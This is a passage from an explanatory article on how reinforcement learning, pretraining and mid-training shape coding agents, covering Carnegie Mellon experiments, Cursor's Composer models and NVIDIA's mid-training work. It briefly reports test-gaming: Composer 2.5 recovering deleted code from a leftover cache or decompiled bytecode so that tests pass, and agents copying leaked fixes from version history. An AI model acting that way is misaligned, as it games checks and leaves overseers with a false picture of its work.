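RL on the kinds of problems covered in pretraining raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, consistently raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. The Carnegie Mellon researchers argue that this reconciles the conflicting findings about RL, because RL sharpens skills that pretraining covered well and expands what the model can do when the practice problems are slightly too hard for it.

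The longer problems use the same arithmetic as the shorter ones, so the expansion is in length. A second experiment tested whether RL can carry reasoning from a familiar setting, such as stories about zoos, to an unfamiliar one, such as stories about schools. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in the familiar setting, but only two-operation problems, in varying amounts, in the new one. RL then gave the model equal practice in both settings at every length.

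When the new setting was absent from pretraining or made up 0.1% of it, the skill did not transfer, despite RL on 100,000 problems in that setting. At 1%, it transferred even to problems with 20 operations. That 1% was about 100 million tokens, or at least 49,000 examples, since no problem was longer than 2,048 tokens.

That threshold probably doesn't carry over to larger models, because their broader pretraining gives them more related material to draw on. Sun and colleagues used RL to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in a language invented after its pretraining. That model had presumably been trained on a great deal of other code, whereas the small arithmetic model had been trained only on its word problems.

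The third experiment compared RL with mid-training under a fixed compute budget. The Carnegie Mellon researchers estimated that one RL problem with six rollouts uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of next-token training. They trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the split. Using 20% of the budget for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while using 80% worked better on longer problems. Mixing the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longer problems. This suggests that mid-training is the more compute-efficient way to learn problems with worked examples, and that RL helps more with problems beyond those.

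### Why RL needs an occasional success

These results have a common cause in the mathematics of RL. With a pass-or-fail reward, the score that training tries to raise is

J = Σ π(y) · r(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes attempt y, and r(y) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The direction in which training moves the weights is

∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

Each successful solution is therefore weighted by how often the model already produces it. A solution that the model writes once in a billion attempts gets a weight of one billionth, and in practice never appears among the rollouts.

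Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a way to measure whether a pretrained model makes good solutions often enough. They compare the model, π̂, with a reference, π, that writes good answers:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

The probability is over problems x and answers y drawn from the reference. Cov_N is the share of the reference's answers that the model is at least N times less likely than the reference to write, so a lower value means better coverage. Suppose the reference always writes one particular solution to each problem, and the model writes that solution once in 50 attempts on 90% of the problems and once in a million on the rest. Then Cov₁₀₀ is 10%. A few hundred attempts per problem would find that solution for nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second.

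Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which makes N attempts and keeps the best one. They are more cautious about RL methods such as GRPO, which are thought to need some form of coverage, although that requirement is less well understood.

Their work also complicates the chess result, because a lower pretraining loss does not always mean better coverage. The loss is an average over all the text, while coverage depends on the answers the model finds most unlikely. In a small graph-reasoning task, coverage got worse late in training while the loss kept improving. The chess models varied widely in size and amount of pretraining, which probably made loss a better predictor of the results. Loss could mislead a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model.

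The theory is more encouraging for long answers. Chen and colleagues show that coverage can avoid an exponential dependence on the length of an answer, even though the total loss grows with length. Long answers may therefore not need exponentially many attempts. But this result assumes that the pretraining data contains good solutions with reasonable frequency, which is doubtful for agents, since ordinary web text contains few complete records of someone working at a computer for hours.

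Drawing more rollouts did little to make up for rare successes when Bansal and colleagues trained on questions that a 1-billion-parameter model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. RL with 64 rollouts per question reached about the same final accuracy as RL with 5, and used more compute for most of training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard for the model being trained. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 with synthetic data, training on outcomes alone became less effective as the chains of reasoning got longer.

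RL can still teach a model to do things the pretrained model could not, because the model's weights are shared across tasks. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, practice on the middle range of problems also improved results on the longest ones, and experiments with the rewrite grammar showed a similar progression. RL requires occasional success from the model as it is at each point in training, so the Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend retesting the pool of tasks as the model improves.

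## Cursor's Composer models

The models in those experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, while a commercial agent can have a trillion. Commercial developers seldom say what they changed between versions of an agent, which makes it hard to trace an improvement to pretraining or to RL. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has disclosed more than most. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it released four versions of its own coding model, Composer. For one upgrade it kept the same pretrained model and did much more RL, and for the next it changed the starting model, added mid-training and ran RL again.

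The *Composer 2 Technical Report* has scores for the first three versions and for Kimi K2.5, the model from which Composer 2 started. Cursor ran all of them in its own harness:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 (October 2025) | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
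| Composer 2 (March 2026) | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

In SWE-bench Multilingual, a model must fix reported bugs in public software projects, and in Terminal-Bench it must complete tasks on the command line. CursorBench is Cursor's private benchmark of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.

### Twenty times more RL on one pretrained model

According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company kept Composer 1's pretrained model and scaled RL up 20-fold, and post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Scores rose by 6.2 points on CursorBench, 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. If gains grow with the logarithm of RL compute, as they did in the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 to 7 points.

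Cursor also says the gains were largest on challenging tasks. Almost any improvement would produce part of that pattern, because a model that already completes 90% of the easy tasks can gain at most ten percentage points on them. Still, the pattern suggests that the extra RL did more than fix occasional mistakes on tasks that Composer 1 nearly always finished.

So RL can keep improving a commercial agent even after RL has used more compute than pretraining. But these scores are averages, so they don't show whether RL sharpened skills the pretrained model already had or added new ones. Distinguishing the two would require sampling repeatedly from Composer 1's pretrained model.

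The two versions differed in more than the amount of RL. Composer 1.5 was the first to summarise its own work when it ran out of context, which Cursor trained it to do during RL. Some of the gain may come from this new skill rather than from the larger amount of RL.

Composer 1's starting point is a larger gap in the evidence. When the model came out, Willison (2025), in *Composer*, pointed out that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from someone else's open model. When asked about this directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush said that the company's main focus was RL post-training. If Cursor started from another developer's model, that developer may already have trained it by RL on agent tasks, and Cursor's 20-fold increase would include only Cursor's share of the RL. The comparison with pretraining compute would then also rest on an estimate of another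 company's training run.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor first mid-trained it on data that was mostly code. Most of the mid-training compute went to sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase then used sequences of up to 256,000 tokens to prepare the model for long contexts, followed by a brief SFT phase on coding tasks.

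During RL, the model worked in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the product. Cursor used each task only once and favoured harder tasks later in the run, judging difficulty by the number of turns and reasoning tokens a task took. The reward covered correctness, good engineering practice and brevity, with the largest length penalties on easy requests. Cursor also added rewards as problems appeared, such as when the model stopped using any tool except the terminal.

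This mixed reward led Cursor to drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts all produce correct code, and seven score 1.00 while a slightly wordy one scores 0.99. With the division, the wordy rollout gets an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it had failed and scored zero. Without the division, a small difference in style has only a small effect on training.

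Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The benchmark table has no entry for the model between mid-training and RL, so how much each stage contributed is unknown.

The smallest of these gains may come mostly from a difference in harness. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Cursor measured 65.1. By Moonshot's figure, Composer 2 is only 0.7 points ahead, and Cursor calls the two models similar on this benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 is still nearly 11 points ahead of the 50.8 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5.

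In Cursor's harness, Kimi K2.5 was about level with Composer 1.5 on both public benchmarks, but it trailed even Composer 1 on CursorBench. Cursor had trained the Composer models in this harness on requests like those in CursorBench. CursorBench therefore probably measures, in part, familiarity with Cursor's tools and the way its users write, which RL in the same setting would teach directly.

### Whether Kimi K2.5 was already an agent

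Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model only in the sense that it started from that model. Schmid (2026), in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, reports that Moonshot had already used RL to teach K2.5 to split a job among sub-agents working in parallel. The published K2.5 also scored 47.3 on Terminal-Bench, which shows that it could do agent work without any training by Cursor.

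Composer 2 probably inherited some agentic RL from Moonshot. Cursor might have obtained a checkpoint from before that RL, but its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the starting point of both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 as an open-source checkpoint, which suggests the published model. Composer 2's lead over Kimi K2.5 shows what more mid-training and more RL can add to an existing agent, but it is a poor guide to how far RL can take a true base model.

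Cursor's connection to Kimi became public only after the launch. Cursor had not mentioned it, and co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission a miss, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor had added mid-training and large amounts of RL to Moonshot's model.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the starting model. The Decoder reports that he said a quarter of the pretraining came from it, which is a different quantity.

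### Loss as a predictor of reward

Cursor ran a smaller test on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, to find out whether mid-training improves results after RL. It mid-trained the model with three amounts of compute, then gave each checkpoint SFT on a small dataset and an identical RL run. The checkpoints with lower loss earned higher reward after the same number of RL steps.

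This experiment isolates mid-training much better than the comparison between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, because only the amount of mid-training varied. But it used just three checkpoints, which would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if loss and reward were unrelated. Reward was measured after a fixed number of steps, so it is also unclear whether the better checkpoints learned faster during RL or started with higher reward.

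Cursor itself did not follow loss when it chose a starting model. It gave three open models three tests:

| Model | Library questions answered | File-reconstruction error | Loss on Cursor's codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The questions covered facts about software libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. In the second test, a model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The error is the average distance, in characters, from the correct text. The loss is the total over Cursor's private code, which none of the models should have seen in training.

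DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, and Kimi K2.5's loss was about 18% higher. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5 because it had strong results overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. So although Cursor found loss informative for comparing checkpoints of one model, it gave loss less weight when comparing different models.

Cursor deliberately left coding-agent benchmarks out of this choice, reasoning that agentic and long-task abilities can change drastically during RL, so early scores predict final ones less well. In effect, Cursor expects earlier training to supply knowledge and RL to supply competence at long tasks. It gives no figures for the claim, but it based a very large training run on that assumption.

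### Average and best-of-K scores

During Composer 2's RL, Cursor tracked the average score and the best-of-K score, the best result among K attempts at the same task. Both rose steadily on held-out tasks. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve tasks rather than concentrating on ones it already knew. If so, RL expanded what the model could do, which would contradict what Yue and colleagues found for single-turn answers.

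The inference depends on the size of K, which Cursor doesn't give. At a small K, sharpening alone raises both scores. If RL raised a model's chance of completing a task from 10% to 30% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts would rise from 57% to 94%, without any new kind of solution. The base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their RL versions. A rise in best-of-256 would therefore be strong evidence of expansion, while a rise in best-of-8 could come from either sharpening or expansion.

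It is also unclear what the scores measure, because Cursor describes the result as reward in one place and performance in another. The training reward includes brevity and style, so a higher best-of-K reward could partly reflect neater code on tasks that the model already completed. The curves do show that Composer 2 became more reliable without losing coverage at the K that Cursor used.

### Summaries that the model learns to write

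A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long coding task soon produces more than that. The harness usually handles this by compaction, shortening the record of the work so far by either asking a model for a summary or dropping the oldest text. Both methods can discard something the agent needs later.

Cursor instead made the summary part of what Composer learns during RL. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the procedure:

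1. Composer works on the task until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a short request for a summary.
3. Composer reasons about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. It continues from that summary and some saved state, such as its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. When the context fills up again, the cycle repeats.

One rollout can therefore be a chain of several stretches of work, and the trainer applies the final reward to every token the model wrote in it, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out the name of a test that still fails, the rollout is more likely to fail, so training makes such omissions rarer. Chaining also lets the model learn from attempts much longer than its context window, which matters for tasks that need hundreds of actions.

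Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt on difficult software tasks. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. The trained summaries halved the error that compaction caused on CursorBench, with compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

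The comparison somewhat favours the trained method, because Composer had practised with the short prompt and presumably not with the long one. It still shows that RL improved summarising during long tasks, which careful prompting handled less well. Composer's pretrained model could surely summarise text already, but its pretraining data probably contained few summaries that the writer then had to rely on to finish a job, since ordinary documents rarely record them.

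One of Cursor's examples is a Terminal-Bench task that several strong models fail. The agent has to build the video game Doom for a type of processor that a supplied program simulates. An early Composer checkpoint solved it in 170 turns, summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. In one summary, the model recorded that the simulator's system-call numbers differed from the usual ones, listed the errors already fixed, told "the next assistant" that the expected image file had never appeared, and suggested finding out which part of the program was aborting. This single success doesn't show how often Composer would solve such a task.

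*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach as Cursor, training a model to carry out tasks and write summaries together. It describes the combination of compaction and RL as underexplored.

### What changed in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026 and again started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor reports 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, gains of 7.6 and 6.1 points over Composer 2. On a harder version of CursorBench, the score rose from 52.2 to 63.2.

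Most of the changes concerned RL, though Cursor also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) in mid-training. One change addressed the difficulty of assigning credit in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects its final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and computed the model's token probabilities with the hint present. It then trained the model to assign similar probabilities at that turn without the hint.

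That method is elicitation almost by definition, because the teacher is the same model with a reminder in its prompt. Training can only make habitual what the model already does when prompted well.

The other main change suggests that environments matter. As RL went on, the model began to solve most of its training problems, which left little contrast between rollouts to learn from. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase without breaking the rest. Composer must then rebuild the feature, and its original tests determine the reward.

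Some of these tasks had unintended solutions. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The model passed these tests by reverse engineering, so its training scores overstated its progress at rebuilding features. These cases also show that RL can reward a skill that nobody meant to train.

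Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into Cursor's own additional training and RL. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for the other 15%, and for a quarter of Composer 2's compute as Robinson said, then Cursor's own contribution less than doubled, from about 3 times the compute behind Kimi K2.5 to about 5.7 times. Yet the Terminal-Bench score rose 7.6 points, compared with 7.9 after the 20-fold increase in RL for Composer 1.5, and the SWE-bench Multilingual score rose 6.1 points, compared with 9.0. Better tasks and feedback could explain this, and so could a starting model that gains more from each unit of RL. The compute figures also include mid-training, so the growth in RL alone can't be worked out from them.

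### How much rests on Cursor's own tests

Cursor built CursorBench because it found that public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description. For the SWE-bench sets, the medians are 7 to 10 lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters. In one example, the agent gets logs and a terse complaint that a job reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The cause is a bug in a build tool that carries an error over from one attempt to the next.

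The tasks are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's training data, but outsiders cannot rerun them. Cursor also replaces the benchmark as its models improve, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the version in its technical report and 52.2 on the later one. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on the later version, a gain of 11 points. Comparing that score with Composer 2's 61.3 would make the gain look like only 2 points.

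Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides one outside check on Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the company's Coding Agent Index in Cursor's harness. It placed behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both run at a high reasoning setting in their own developers' harnesses. The three models rank in the same order on CursorBench at their highest settings. But Composer 2.5 beat both rivals when Artificial Analysis ran them in Cursor's harness, which is one more sign that harness and model have to fit each other. On Terminal-Bench alone, GPT-5.5 leads by 13 points.

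This check confirms roughly how good Composer 2.5 is, but outsiders would need the checkpoints from before and after RL to measure how much each training stage contributed. Cursor has also described updating Composer several times a day by RL on real user sessions, so the version that users get may change between two tests.

The next model will be even harder to compare with its predecessors, because its size, pretraining and range of tasks will all change at once. Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, the new model is also meant to work beyond coding. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), has since renamed the product Grok Build.

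## Agent transcripts added before reinforcement learning

NVIDIA has measured the effect of mid-training more directly than Cursor did. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives a full mid-training recipe for coding agents and compares models trained with and without it.

NVIDIA gives two reasons for a separate mid-training stage. It pretrains its models on sequences of 8,000 tokens, but a whole code repository or a long agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can handle documents that long, but a very long SFT stage can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. NVIDIA therefore mid-trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and kept SFT short.

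### What NVIDIA mixed together

Most of the data comes from ordinary software development. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, together with its description and the discussion about it.

| Data | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Pull requests and the issues they address | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% |
| Text repeated from pretraining | 20.0% |
| Agent transcripts | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 5.0% |
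| File histories and edits across several files | 3.0% |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% |

The repositories had to have files that depend on one another. For most languages, at least 20% of a repository's code files had to import another file from the same repository, and the researchers placed such files close together. The model therefore had to use code that it had read tens of thousands of tokens earlier. The repeated pretraining text was meant to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew.

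The transcripts came from more than a million task attempts, with about 30 million tool calls in more than ten harnesses. NVIDIA saved its best transcripts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and used the rest at this stage, including some generated by older models.

Singhal and colleagues left the computer's output out of the loss, as RL trainers do, which is called masking the tool output. After SFT, the model scored 37.8 on SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports, all from Python projects) with masking and 27.5 without it. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy file dumps and error logs takes capacity away from learning what to do next.

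At the learning rate NVIDIA chose for the smaller model, 100 billion tokens of mid-training lowered its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 79.7 to 61.7, despite the repeated pretraining text. A rate one-fifth as high lowered the score by less than a point, but in early runs it led to smaller gains on agent tasks.

### Scores after identical fine-tuning

Singhal and colleagues used two models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion). They gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100 billion tokens of agent transcripts, which mostly came from another developer's model, GLM-5.2. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. DeepSWE consists of long engineering tasks that its developers wrote from scratch.

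| Model and mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, none | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | – |
| Lightning, 500 billion tokens | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | – |
| Super, none | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 |
| Super, 280 billion tokens | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 |

The smaller model improved on all three benchmarks. On Verified, it made most of its gain by 100 billion tokens, while on Multilingual it kept improving up to 500 billion. Mid-training also cut the share of its SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed because they filled the context window, from 4.1% to 0.6%.

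The results for the larger model are mixed. Singhal and colleagues don't treat its losses on Multilingual and Pro as a consistent effect, partly because they did not appear after a shorter SFT stage. The 1.4-point gain on Verified may not be consistent either, since scores there vary by about a point between runs. The four-point gain on DeepSWE is clearer, although scores there vary by about two points. That gain was six points after the shorter SFT, so the longer SFT taught the model without mid-training some of what the mid-trained model had already learned.

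Each comparison rests on a single training run. The researchers also did not test whether using the same tokens for longer pretraining or longer SFT would have worked as well.

They argue that mid-training enables the smaller model to solve new tasks, as well as making it more reliable, because pass@3 improved on every benchmark. Three attempts are too few to show this, because greater reliability alone also raises pass@3.

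These scores also come from models after SFT, so they don't show how much mid-training adds to an agent that then goes through RL. The only RL test ran for 20 steps on the smaller model with one random seed. The mid-trained version led by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified before RL (63.2 against 61.2) and by 2.6 points afterward, but neither version improved.

That test was unlikely to show that mid-training makes RL more effective, even if it does. The test was short, and it used only training tasks that both versions sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This filter would have removed any tasks that only the mid-trained version could solve, which are the tasks where RL would have had something new to reinforce.

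### The effect of the transcripts

Singhal and colleagues mid-trained the smaller model for 100 billion tokens, once with the transcripts and once without. After the full SFT, the model scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 60.5 with mid-training that excluded the transcripts and 63.5 with mid-training that included them. The corresponding scores on Multilingual were 55.9, 57.1 and 59.6.

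A tenth of the data, about 10 billion tokens, produced roughly 80% of the gain on Verified and two-thirds of the gain on Multilingual. Extending SFT from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the Verified score of the model without mid-training by 2.6 points. All these differences are small enough that run-to-run variation could change them noticeably.

The transcripts mattered more outside OpenHands, the harness used for the scores above. On the same tasks in five other harnesses, the model without mid-training scored 42.1 to 52.0. After mid-training with transcripts, it scored 59.9 to 63.1 in four of them and 50.0 in the fifth. Mid-training raised the average across all six harnesses by 11.6 points, and the software data alone accounted for 1.8 of those points.

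The model without mid-training already fixed many of these bugs in OpenHands. Much of the gain from the transcripts therefore came from learning to use that skill with unfamiliar tools, which fits the elicitation account. The benefit did not depend much on how often a harness appeared in the data. In an early version of the collection, Claude Code accounted for 1.3% of transcripts and OpenHands for 14%, yet the score rose by 14.9 points in Claude Code and 3.8 in OpenHands.

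### Predicting results from the base model

Developers want to know whether mid-training has worked before they run SFT and RL. Agent benchmarks are unreliable at that stage because the model cannot yet work properly in a harness. Singhal and colleagues tried four substitutes. In one, the model had to rebuild a file from its edit history, and in another, it had to complete a line of code using information from other files. The other two measured the model's loss on unseen repositories and unseen agent transcripts.

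Scores on all four tests improved with mid-training, but they did not predict scores after SFT well enough to guide choices about the recipe. Choosing data by the file-rebuilding score, for example, would favor data that closely resembles the test. A model given 10 billion tokens of mid-training rebuilt 1.3% of files exactly when the data had no file histories, and 29.8% when file histories and similar edits made up half of it. The full recipe scored lower than 29.8% after 500 billion tokens.

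Cursor's finding that checkpoints with lower loss later earned higher reward can be consistent with NVIDIA's result, because Cursor varied only the amount of mid-training, whereas NVIDIA was choosing between mixtures of different data. A score can track the amount of training well and still be a poor guide to which data to train on.

Singhal and colleagues recommend a short SFT run as a more direct check, but even that gives a rough answer. The mid-trained model led by 0.8 points on Verified and 8.2 on Multilingual after short SFT, and by 3.8 and 3.7 after full SFT.

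### Four other approaches

Developers differ on what to train on at this stage and on what counts as mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which started from Qwen2.5 base models, focused on fixing software, as did *SWE-Universe*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report from IQuest Research, describes a general agent with 320 billion parameters. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used no transcripts.

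| Work | Training at this stage | Gain | RL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev* | 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, 3.1 billion of transcripts | SWE-bench Verified after SFT: 56.6 to 58.5 (72B model), 53.0 to 56.1 (32B) | No |
| *SWE-Universe* | 30 billion tokens of successful transcripts | SWE-bench Verified: 50.3 to over 61 | Only on other models |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Ordinary text, questions with answers, transcripts | Not isolated | Yes, after SFT |
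| Lei and colleagues | RL on reaching states of an environment | ScienceWorld after RL: 49.6 to 55.5 (4B model) | Yes |

*daVinci-Dev* arranged each pull request in the order an agent would work: the issue, the full contents of the files that needed changing, a summary, and then the edits in sequence. Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the summaries and improved the commit messages. The pull requests therefore resembled agent transcripts, but without tool calls or test results.

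This may be why the pull requests helped more here than NVIDIA's software data did. They raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.0 to 46.4 with a small SFT set, and from 56.6 to 58.2 with a stronger one. Adding the transcripts to the stronger setup brought the score to only 58.5. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the pull requests added 1.1 points and the transcripts another 2.0.

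NVIDIA attributed a larger share of the gain to transcripts, but its mid-training transcripts differed from those in its SFT data. *daVinci-Dev* reused its successful mid-training transcripts for the stronger SFT, so its mid-training partly taught the same material as that SFT.

*SWE-Universe* had a much larger supply of tasks. It used an agent to turn 33.3 million pull requests into 807,693 environments, each with a fail-to-pass test script. A separate check rejected scripts that only searched the source code for the expected change instead of running the code. Qwen3-Coder-480B then attempted the tasks in five harnesses, and *SWE-Universe* kept 500,000 successful transcripts.

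Qwen3-Next, the model trained on these transcripts, already solved half of SWE-bench Verified, so it was not effectively a base model. Training only on successful transcripts is also closer to a very large SFT run than to NVIDIA's mixture. The gain shows that such transcripts can improve a capable agent, but it is little evidence of whether mid-training prepares a model for RL. The team ran RL on a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32 to 42.

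Neither team masked tool output during this training. The *SWE-Universe* team wanted the model to learn how code and computers respond to its actions. Both teams still saw gains, but neither compared its model with one trained with tool output masked, so the gains don't contradict NVIDIA's result.

The *IQuest-Q1* developers built more than a million task environments, ran an agent once on each, and used the valid, complete transcripts for mid-training. They then applied SFT, RL in several domains, and distillation from four specialist models. The finished model scored 64.6 on DeepSWE v1.1. That score reflects all of these stages, and there was no version without mid-training to compare it with, so it doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

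The method Lei and colleagues call mid-training is RL with a different source of tasks. A program takes random actions in a text-based world, such as a simulated household, and records what it observes. The researchers keep observations that recur when they replay the same actions three times. The model starts from the same initial state and earns a reward if its own actions lead to an observation that matches the recorded one. After this stage, the model trains by RL on ordinary tasks with instructions.

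With this extra stage, Qwen3-4B reached 92.0% on ALFWorld, a household simulation, against 86.1% with ordinary RL alone. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, it reached 55.5% against 49.6%. This stage added 80 training steps, so part of the gain could come from practice of any kind. However, practice on reaching states in ScienceWorld helped later RL on ALFWorld more than the same amount of practice on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks did (89.4% against 86.9%).

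This is the only one of the four approaches whose gain cannot have come from another model's transcripts. The model learned from the environment, though it started with whatever Qwen3 had already learned. The tasks are also far simpler than repairing software.

### Skills that began in another model

Training on agent transcripts makes it harder to tell whether a skill came from pretraining or RL. If an earlier model learned a skill through RL and wrote transcripts that show it, a new model can learn that skill by next-token prediction before its own RL begins. Researchers who compared the new model before and after RL would then attribute the skill to pretraining or mid-training, even though it came from the earlier model's RL.

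The mathematics shows why this works so well. RL weights each successful attempt y by π(y), the probability that the model already writes it. Training on a teacher's successful transcripts moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ μ(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

where μ(y), the probability that the teacher writes y, takes the place of π(y) as the weight on each success. Suppose the model would write a particular solution once in 10,000 attempts, while the teacher writes it half the time. Imitation then gives that solution 5,000 times as much weight. A model that almost never succeeds can therefore still learn from the teacher's successes.

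The best example of a skill taught in these projects is repairing a bug in an unfamiliar repository, which involves finding the right file, editing it, running the tests and revising the edit when they fail. *daVinci-Dev* ran GLM-4.6 on such tasks in the SWE-agent harness, up to four times per task, and kept about 18,500 transcripts in which the tests passed and 55,500 in which they failed. Each successful transcript was used three times in training, so that the model saw as many successes as failures.

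Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, was then trained to predict these transcripts token by token, a stage called mid-training. It attempted no tasks and received no rewards during this training. Without any supervised fine-tuning, it solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified, or 54.8% when mid-training also included Python pull requests. According to *daVinci-Dev*, the models could work as agents straight after mid-training only if it included the transcripts.

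The skill therefore passed from GLM-4.6 to a model with no RL of its own. It is less certain that RL created the skill, because *daVinci-Dev* does not describe how GLM-4.6 acquired it. The link to RL is clearer in the earlier mathematics experiments, where a small Qwen model gained coverage by imitating the RL-trained DeepSeek-R1. Together, the two cases make it likely that agent skills can also pass from RL into another model's training data.

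SFT on just the 18,500 successful transcripts, with no mid-training, was enough for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to score 56.6. So few examples can hardly have taught it to program, which gives some support to the view that the transcripts only brought out what the model already knew from pretraining. But the transcripts average about 38,000 tokens each, including the tool output, and show every step from reading the issue to passing the tests, which is enough to teach a way of working. The simplest explanation is that pretraining supplied most of the knowledge of code and the transcripts supplied the procedure.

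Researchers could find out how much of that procedure comes from RL by collecting transcripts from one teacher before and after its RL, then training a copy of the same base model on each set. If both copies did equally well, the teacher's RL would have added little that was useful to them. None of these projects ran this test.

NVIDIA's baseline has the same problem. Singhal and colleagues gave even the models without mid-training 100 billion tokens of SFT, mostly on transcripts from GLM-5.2. The Lightning score of 60.7 therefore reflects both pretraining and another model's transcripts. The comparison still isolates the effect of mid-training, since every version got the same SFT, but none of its scores measures how well an agent performs with pretraining alone.

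Transcripts can pass on bad habits too. An agent may find the finished fix in the project's version history, copy it and pass the tests, and a model trained on that transcript learns to look for leaked answers. NVIDIA filters out such cases, along with unfinished attempts and repetitive loops. Filtering removed 8,935 of the 859,176 transcripts in its early collection. All but 16 of those removed were unfinished attempts or loops that ended in failure. Few transcripts may have contained leaked solutions, or the filter may have missed them.

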